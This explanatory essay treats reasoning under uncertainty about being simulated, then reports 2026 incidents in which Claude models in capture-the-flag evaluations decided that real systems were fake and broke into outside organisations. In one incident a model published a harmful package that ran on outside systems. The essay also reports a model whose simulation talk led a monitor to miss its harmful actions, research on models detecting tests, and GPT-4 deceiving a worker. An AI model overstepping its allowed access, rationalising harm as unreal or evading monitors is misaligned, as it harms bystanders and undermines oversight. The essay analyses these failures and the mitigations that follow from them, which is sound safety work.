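So far the agent has chosen one action at a time, by estimating where it probably is and what would be best there. It could instead choose a single *policy* for all the situations it can't tell apart, and judge that policy by its combined results across them.

AI agents may actually face this problem. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that an AI agent could know that people are running simulations of it and still not know whether it is one of the simulated copies. Such an agent would only need to be advanced enough for its task.

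With n drills for every real shift, a policy of always skipping the safety routine gains nG − L in total. Choosing one action at a time gives an expected gain of that total divided by n + 1, so the two methods favor the same choice. They can disagree if the number of drills is uncertain. Suppose the maker tosses a fair coin to decide whether to run 3,998 drills or none, and there is one real shift either way. With G = 1 and L = 999, the policy of skipping has an expected total of 1,999 − 999 = 1,000, so it is worth adopting. A robot choosing one action at a time has to assign a probability p to its shift being real. If it gives each result of the toss probability 1/2 and divides that equally among the runs under that result, p is about 0.5 and it does the routine. If it follows Thomas's method, the odds of a drill are 1,999 to 1 and it skips the routine.

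The policy calculation avoids the dispute about self-locating belief because it uses only the coin's probabilities. But it assumes that the agent or its designer cares about the total gains and losses across all runs. An agent that cared only about its own run would still have to consider which run it was in.

The methods also differ when one run affects another. Suppose the maker gives the robot one drill, then gives it a real shift only if it followed the safe procedure in the drill. Only the shift has value, which is 10 if the robot follows the safe procedure and 25 if it takes a shortcut. The robot can't tell the drill from the shift and doesn't remember the drill afterward.

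- If it expects to follow the procedure in the other run, each location has probability 1/2. Taking the shortcut gains 15 on the shift and forfeits 10 in the drill, an average gain of 2.5, so it wants to take the shortcut.
- If it expects always to take the shortcut, it will never get a shift, so it must be in the drill. It then wants to follow the procedure.

Neither expectation is stable. Comparing policies is simple, because always following the procedure earns 10 and always taking the shortcut earns nothing. If the robot can randomise, taking the shortcut with probability q earns an expected (1 − q)(10 + 15q), which peaks at about 10.4 when q = 1/6. This problem has the same structure as one that game theorists call the absent-minded driver.

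Choosing a policy in advance can also change how an agent responds to threats. On Elga's account, Dr. Evil surrenders because he might be the duplicate, who will be tortured unless he surrenders. If he could fix a policy before the Philosophy Defense Force made the duplicate, and cared only about himself, he would choose never to surrender, because only the duplicate would be tortured. A Force that foresaw this would gain nothing by creating the duplicate. But once Dr. Evil has read the Force's message, he might be the duplicate, so he has a strong reason to abandon the policy. A designer who chooses an agent's program in advance doesn't face this conflict.

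### Whether simulated things are real

The drop-out result depends on the assumption that nothing the agent does in a simulation matters. Chalmers's view of virtual worlds makes this hard to assume in every case. In his 2022 book *Reality+*, quoted at length in Schneider's *Illusory world skepticism*, he argues that objects in a virtual world are real objects made of bits. He responds to the line in the film *The Matrix* that there is no spoon by saying there is "a digital spoon".

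If simulated people are also conscious, a simulated explosion that kills them is a real harm. In a complete enough simulation, each action might have the same value as it would in an unsimulated world. Then

EU(a) = p × U(a) + (1 − p) × U(a) = U(a)

and p disappears again. The agent should still act as if its surroundings were real, but because everything counts in a simulation instead of because nothing does. Hanson reaches nearly the same conclusion about simulations that faithfully reproduce all of history, including the future. He thinks only people who want to influence "real" history, or to be well thought of by "real" people, would have a reason to act differently there.

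However, an object can be real without mattering much. The person who answers the robot's phone call in a drill may be a few lines of script, and an unnecessary call to it harms nobody. The stakes depend on whether anyone in the simulation can be harmed and whether its events affect anything outside, and we can't determine either from Chalmers's claim about objects.

Schneider, a philosopher, accepts that simulated worlds are real but denies that this answers scepticism. She imagines Pandora, a superintelligent AI that builds a world to deceive its inhabitants, with false laws of physics, a false history and an invented religion. Everything in it is made of real bits, yet the inhabitants are wrong about nearly everything. Schneider contrasts this with climate models and simulations of particle collisions, whose makers aim for accuracy. Her "illusory world skepticism" is the view that we might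 be in a deceptive simulation.

She says the likelihood may be below 10%, but she considers it too high to dismiss if the simulation argument is correct. She argues that the builders of a world-scale simulation would probably be superintelligent AIs, and that AI systems already deceive people. For example, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it was a visually impaired human so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. This seems weak support for a Pandora, because GPT-4 lied to get past an obstacle, which is little evidence of how often an AI would build a whole world to deceive its inhabitants.

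Her distinction still matters for the stakes, because actions in an illusory world can have real consequences that the agent doesn't expect. The valve may exist and opening it may do something, but the payoff table describes a plant that isn't there. Neither version of the drop-out result then applies, since the simulated payoffs are neither all equal nor the same as the real ones. A staged test can put an AI agent in this position on a small scale. The files it edits exist, but the company they describe may not, and an agent that can't check has to decide how to treat the files before it knows whether anyone depends on them.

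## Language-model agents that mistook real systems for simulated ones

In 2026, several language-model agents faced the reverse of this problem. While taking staged tests, they reached some real systems that companies depended on.

The main account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which one of its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found six runs, making up three incidents, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations.

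Each run was a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. This was false because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The models had their usual safety training but not the filters that block misuse of the public versions, since the exercises were meant to measure what the models could do. Neither company noticed the open internet connection at the time, nor did the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact.

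| Model | What it reached | What it concluded | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | The company was real, and in two runs it must also be part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | A public registry of software packages | The registry was simulated | Published a harmful package that ran on 15 outside systems, and used credentials from one of them to go further |
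| An internal research model (one run) | A company unrelated to the exercise | At first that the internet was a replica, later that the company was real | Stopped |

Anthropic warned against relying on the table as evidence of progress from the two older models to the newest, the internal research model, because the incidents were isolated and not a controlled comparison. The models had different exercises and met different evidence, and two of them had only one run each.

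### Later findings

Anthropic itself weakened the hopeful reading in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026). It restarted the internal model from the point where the model had recognised the real company and let it take up to ten more actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of these replays. If each further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances are correlated, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

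The September report added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed and a later scan of about 481 million transcripts confirmed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and seven more attempts failed. Between attempts, it broke into another organisation's systems. This model assumed that whatever it could reach belonged to the exercise, though it never called its surroundings simulated.

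METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate all four incidents with access to transcripts and staff, but it does not appear to have published any findings as of early November 2026. Its 5 November report is about how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that the report is separate from the investigation. Most of what follows therefore comes from the company whose models were involved.

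### The date and the certificates as evidence

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern for two reasons. It did not recognise the certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for the identity of websites) behind its connections, although they were genuine, and the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct but which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

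By Bayes' rule, the date should hardly have changed the odds that the system was staged, because a staged system and a real one were nearly equally likely to show it. A staged system normally takes its clock from the machine it runs on, so in 2026 both would show 2026.

The model could reach its conclusion only by assuming that it was still the period when its training data ended. A language model has no internal clock, and most of what it learned concerns the time before that point. But developers release a model some months after its data ends, and people use it for a year or more, so it should expect real systems to show a later date. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the real year being 2026, and a probability of 1 to a staged system showing 2026. Seeing that date multiplies the odds of staging by only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If it mistakenly assigns 0.01 to the real year being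 2026, the same observation multiplies the odds by 100.

Other Claude models have made similar mistakes. When the internal research model saw a date in June 2026, it suggested that the whole test might be running in a sealed replica that was set in the future. In later stress tests, Anthropic recorded a model arguing that certificates on the real internet would be dated 2025 because that was the actual year, although the prompt had given the date as 1 August 2026.

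Unfamiliar certificates are slightly better evidence of a simulation, since a simulated network might well need its own certificates. But authorities issue new ones after a model's training data ends, and many companies route their traffic through equipment that substitutes a company certificate while still connecting to the real internet. Mythos 5 mentioned such equipment when a researcher questioned it in a replay, but gave that explanation little weight.

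The two clues were also not independent signs of staging, because a model with outdated knowledge will find both the date and the certificates strange.

Mythos 5 also explained away evidence that its environment was real. When it found many real websites, it wrote that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. Under Bayes' rule, if artificial-looking details make staging more likely, realistic ones must make it less likely, even if only slightly.

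The internal model investigated more carefully and still got the wrong answer. It ran tests and spent about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) considering whether the internet was real. Some results, such as genuine security certificates, pointed to a real internet, but others looked suspicious, such as replies that seemed to arrive too fast. When the researchers replayed this stretch, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

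### What the instruction was worth

The best reason to believe the exercise was a simulation was that the people who wrote the prompt said so. People who set an exercise normally know what it is connected to, and a model that ignored them would be hard to use. In July, Anthropic called the belief arguably reasonable. It also noted that test environments often include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence that the target is outside the exercise.

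But the models could check another claim in the prompt, that there was no internet access. Once they had reached what looked like the public internet, either that claim was false or somebody had built a convincing imitation. Suppose that of 100,000 exercises with this prompt, 10 are connected to the internet by mistake and 5 contain such an imitation. Before looking around, a model should put the chance of a real connection at 1 in 10,000. After finding what looks like the internet, it should raise that to 10 in 15, or about 67%.

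These numbers are invented, and the answer depends on the ratio of 10 to 5, but misconfiguring a network takes far less effort than imitating thousands of websites. The models should have given the instruction a lot of weight at the start and much less once they found working connections that, according to the instruction, did not exist. Repeating "the prompt says this is a simulation" gave them no reason to trust it more, because someone mistaken about the connection would have written the same prompt.

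None of the prompts said which systems were within the scope of the exercise either, and that information would have mattered more. A model given a list of in-scope systems can leave an unlisted company alone without first determining whether the company is real.

### Whether the stated belief guided the actions

This section has so far treated the models' written reasoning as a record of an inference. In September, Anthropic said its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong because they were based on what Claude said it believed.

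One reason was a test in which separate copies of Mythos 5 each saw a single output from the run, without the rest of the transcript, and judged whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly judged the system to be real at only about 1% of its actions. Some gap would be reasonable, since the copies had not read the prompt saying the environment was simulated. A gap this large is harder to justify, especially because the prompt's other claim had already proved false.

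The researchers also edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting because it believed the target was simulated, the added evidence should have made it act less often.

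When a blunter edit stated in one line that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. When questioned, the model admitted possible harm in 27% of the answers it thought would stay private, compared with 13% of its other answers. Tools that try to read a model's internal activity found weak signs of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic considers inconclusive.

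Researchers outside the company found a similar pattern in another case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during testing. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

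In at least some runs, the models seem to have concluded that the system was simulated because of a wish to finish the task, or whatever plays that role in a language model. It is therefore too simple to say that they made a mistake about reality and then acted sensibly on it.

### What the stakes required

A model could decide to stop without knowing that its surroundings were real. If continuing gains G in a simulation and loses L in reality, continuing has the higher expected utility only when the probability of reality is below G/(G + L).

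When a researcher interrupted a replay and asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was a real outside system, it answered 5%. At that probability, continuing makes sense only if the harm to outsiders would be less than 19 times as bad as losing the flag. Asked why it was going ahead despite the 5%, the model lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%, or less. At 1%, the harm would have to be less than 99 times as bad. Losing a flag in a test matters very little compared with a break-in at an unrelated company, so by its own estimates the model should have stopped.

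Opus 4.7 needs a different calculation because it already thought the company was real, and its doubt was about permission. When asked what the system was, its average probabilities were 47% for a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% for something built for the exercise, and 25% for an unrelated real company. With a 25% chance of attacking a bystander, continuing is justified only if the harm is less than three times the gain. Signs that the model lacked permission changed its behaviour, but proof that the company existed did not, so a better answer to whether the system was simulated would have made no difference.

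One objection is that a model this cautious would be useless for testing. If it stopped whenever there was a 1% chance that its environment was real, its developers could never measure how dangerous it was. This is a real drawback, and it belongs in G. But L depends on the action. Attacking the machine named in the exercise risks little even if the network turns out to be connected, whereas publishing harmful software in a registry that may be public risks a great deal. A model can attack the machine but decline to publish the software, and report why.

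### How well models tell tests from real use

Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. Needham and co-authors made the first systematic measurement of it in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from tests and which from real use.

They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best model reached 0.83 overall, below a simple human baseline of 0.92. The best score on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95.

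Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and material. They used 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether it served a practical need or measured performance. They chose the questions separately for each model because a question that works well for one can fail with another. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families they tested, the newest model scored highest. They report no human baseline, and 0.89 can't fairly be compared with the earlier 0.92 because the transcripts differ.

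Such a score can partly reflect factors other than recognising tests. Li and colleagues found that every judge, regardless of its developer, rated real sessions written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models. The identity of the model that wrote the session accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none.

The AUROC also doesn't show how often models call real use a test. In one of their experiments, six models judged real working sessions with AI agents and, on average, answered "test" about half the time. On a selection of actual tests, three leading models gave that answer more than 83% of the time. The comparison is rough because the questions and judges differed, but it suggests that a "test" answer multiplies the odds of a test by only about 1.6. An agent that started at even odds would then put the probability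 of a test at about 62%.

In these experiments, researchers ask a model directly about a finished transcript. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted, assuming that it answers honestly. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instead examined a model's internal activity in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They found that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate tests from real use, although nobody had trained the model to make the distinction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports the same for six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each. These findings don't establish that the models use this internal difference when choosing what to do.

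None of these studies quite measures the ability needed in the July incidents, which was to tell which systems belonged to the test. The Claude models were right that they were in a test, but they wrongly inferred that everything they touched was part of it. An agent could recognise tests perfectly and still make that error, because a test can have a fictional target but a real network.

### Counting the staged episodes

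A developer knows roughly how many training episodes, tests and real sessions a model goes through, so it could estimate the fraction that are staged. If the model cannot tell these episodes apart, then under the indifference principle that fraction would be the probability that any given episode is staged.

Anthropic suggests that because many of its training environments are simulations, models may be biased to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that the website or application was fake. It was correct about the website each time. The excuse became less common as training went on, so training did not obviously reward it. It was still more common in Mythos 5 than in most other recent models.

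Even an exact count over all episodes might not settle the probability in a given one, because the agent needs the fraction among episodes that look like its own. In the invented example of 100,000 exercises, only 1 in 10,000 was connected to the real internet by mistake, but among exercises in which a model found an apparent internet, the fraction was two in three. To estimate the fraction an agent needs, a developer would have to sort its records by everything the model could see, which would leave few records in each group.

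Because the agent is searching, the episodes in which it gets somewhere unexpected are also not a random sample. A model that tries every route to the flag will find the one that somebody left open, much as an agent that looks for the highest reward finds the broken sensor.

The records may also be wrong. Until July, the developer would have counted all six runs as staged, and its first search of the transcripts missed the January incident. An agent can't estimate how likely it is to put a real system at risk from a log that is wrong in exactly those cases. Taken at face value, the July figures give a rate of 6 runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. By the threshold, an agent that knew nothing else should still hold back from any action whose harm in a real system would be more than about 23,500 times its gain in a staged one.

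### What developers tell models to do

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to behave the same way whether or not it is being tested. When the model meets an obstacle in a long task, Anthropic also asks it to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, to consider what would be at stake if it were real, and to err on the side of caution. This advice is close to the threshold rule stated in words. The three main incidents came later, the earliest in April, so publishing the advice did not prevent them.

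In its July report on the incidents, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 fell short whatever it believed about its environment, and that it most wants a model to recognise a real target and stop without prompting. In September it added that reasoning from "this is simulated" to "aggressive actions are acceptable" is a concern even when the environment is simulated, because models may be unable to tell whether it is.

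There is some evidence about which measures help. Anthropic replayed the incidents with small changes to what the model saw.

| Change | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mythos 5 | Stops in 0% of replays |
| A reminder of the task's scope just before the action | Mythos 5 | Stops in 90% |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | Mythos 5 | Stops in 40% |
| None | Opus 4.7 | Acts against the real company in 69% |
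| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | Opus 4.7 | Acts in 23%, nearly always only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | Opus 4.7 | Acts in 0% |
| Permission to end a broken task without penalty | Internal model | Gives up in 100% soon after its target disappears, but in 40% once it is debating whether the internet is real |

Giving the model clear limits and a way out worked better than giving it evidence about whether its environment was real. Both also worked better early in a course of action, or immediately before a step, than after the model was well under way. An operator can supply them with almost no effort, but someone has to foresee the need, and in the July incidents nobody knew that the network was open.

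The alternative is training, and Anthropic has built exercises that are impossible to complete legitimately and reward the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now calls the omission a mistake. A version of Mythos 5 trained on more of these exercises had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4 for the released model.

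Newer models also took severely harmful actions less often in a simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they had said that the environment was fake, which it was. This kind of test can't easily distinguish a model that is careful with real systems from one that has merely become better or worse at spotting the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

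Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model, even when the model says it knew the situation was simulated. Such claims can also mislead automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify them as harmless. It flagged about half when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results.
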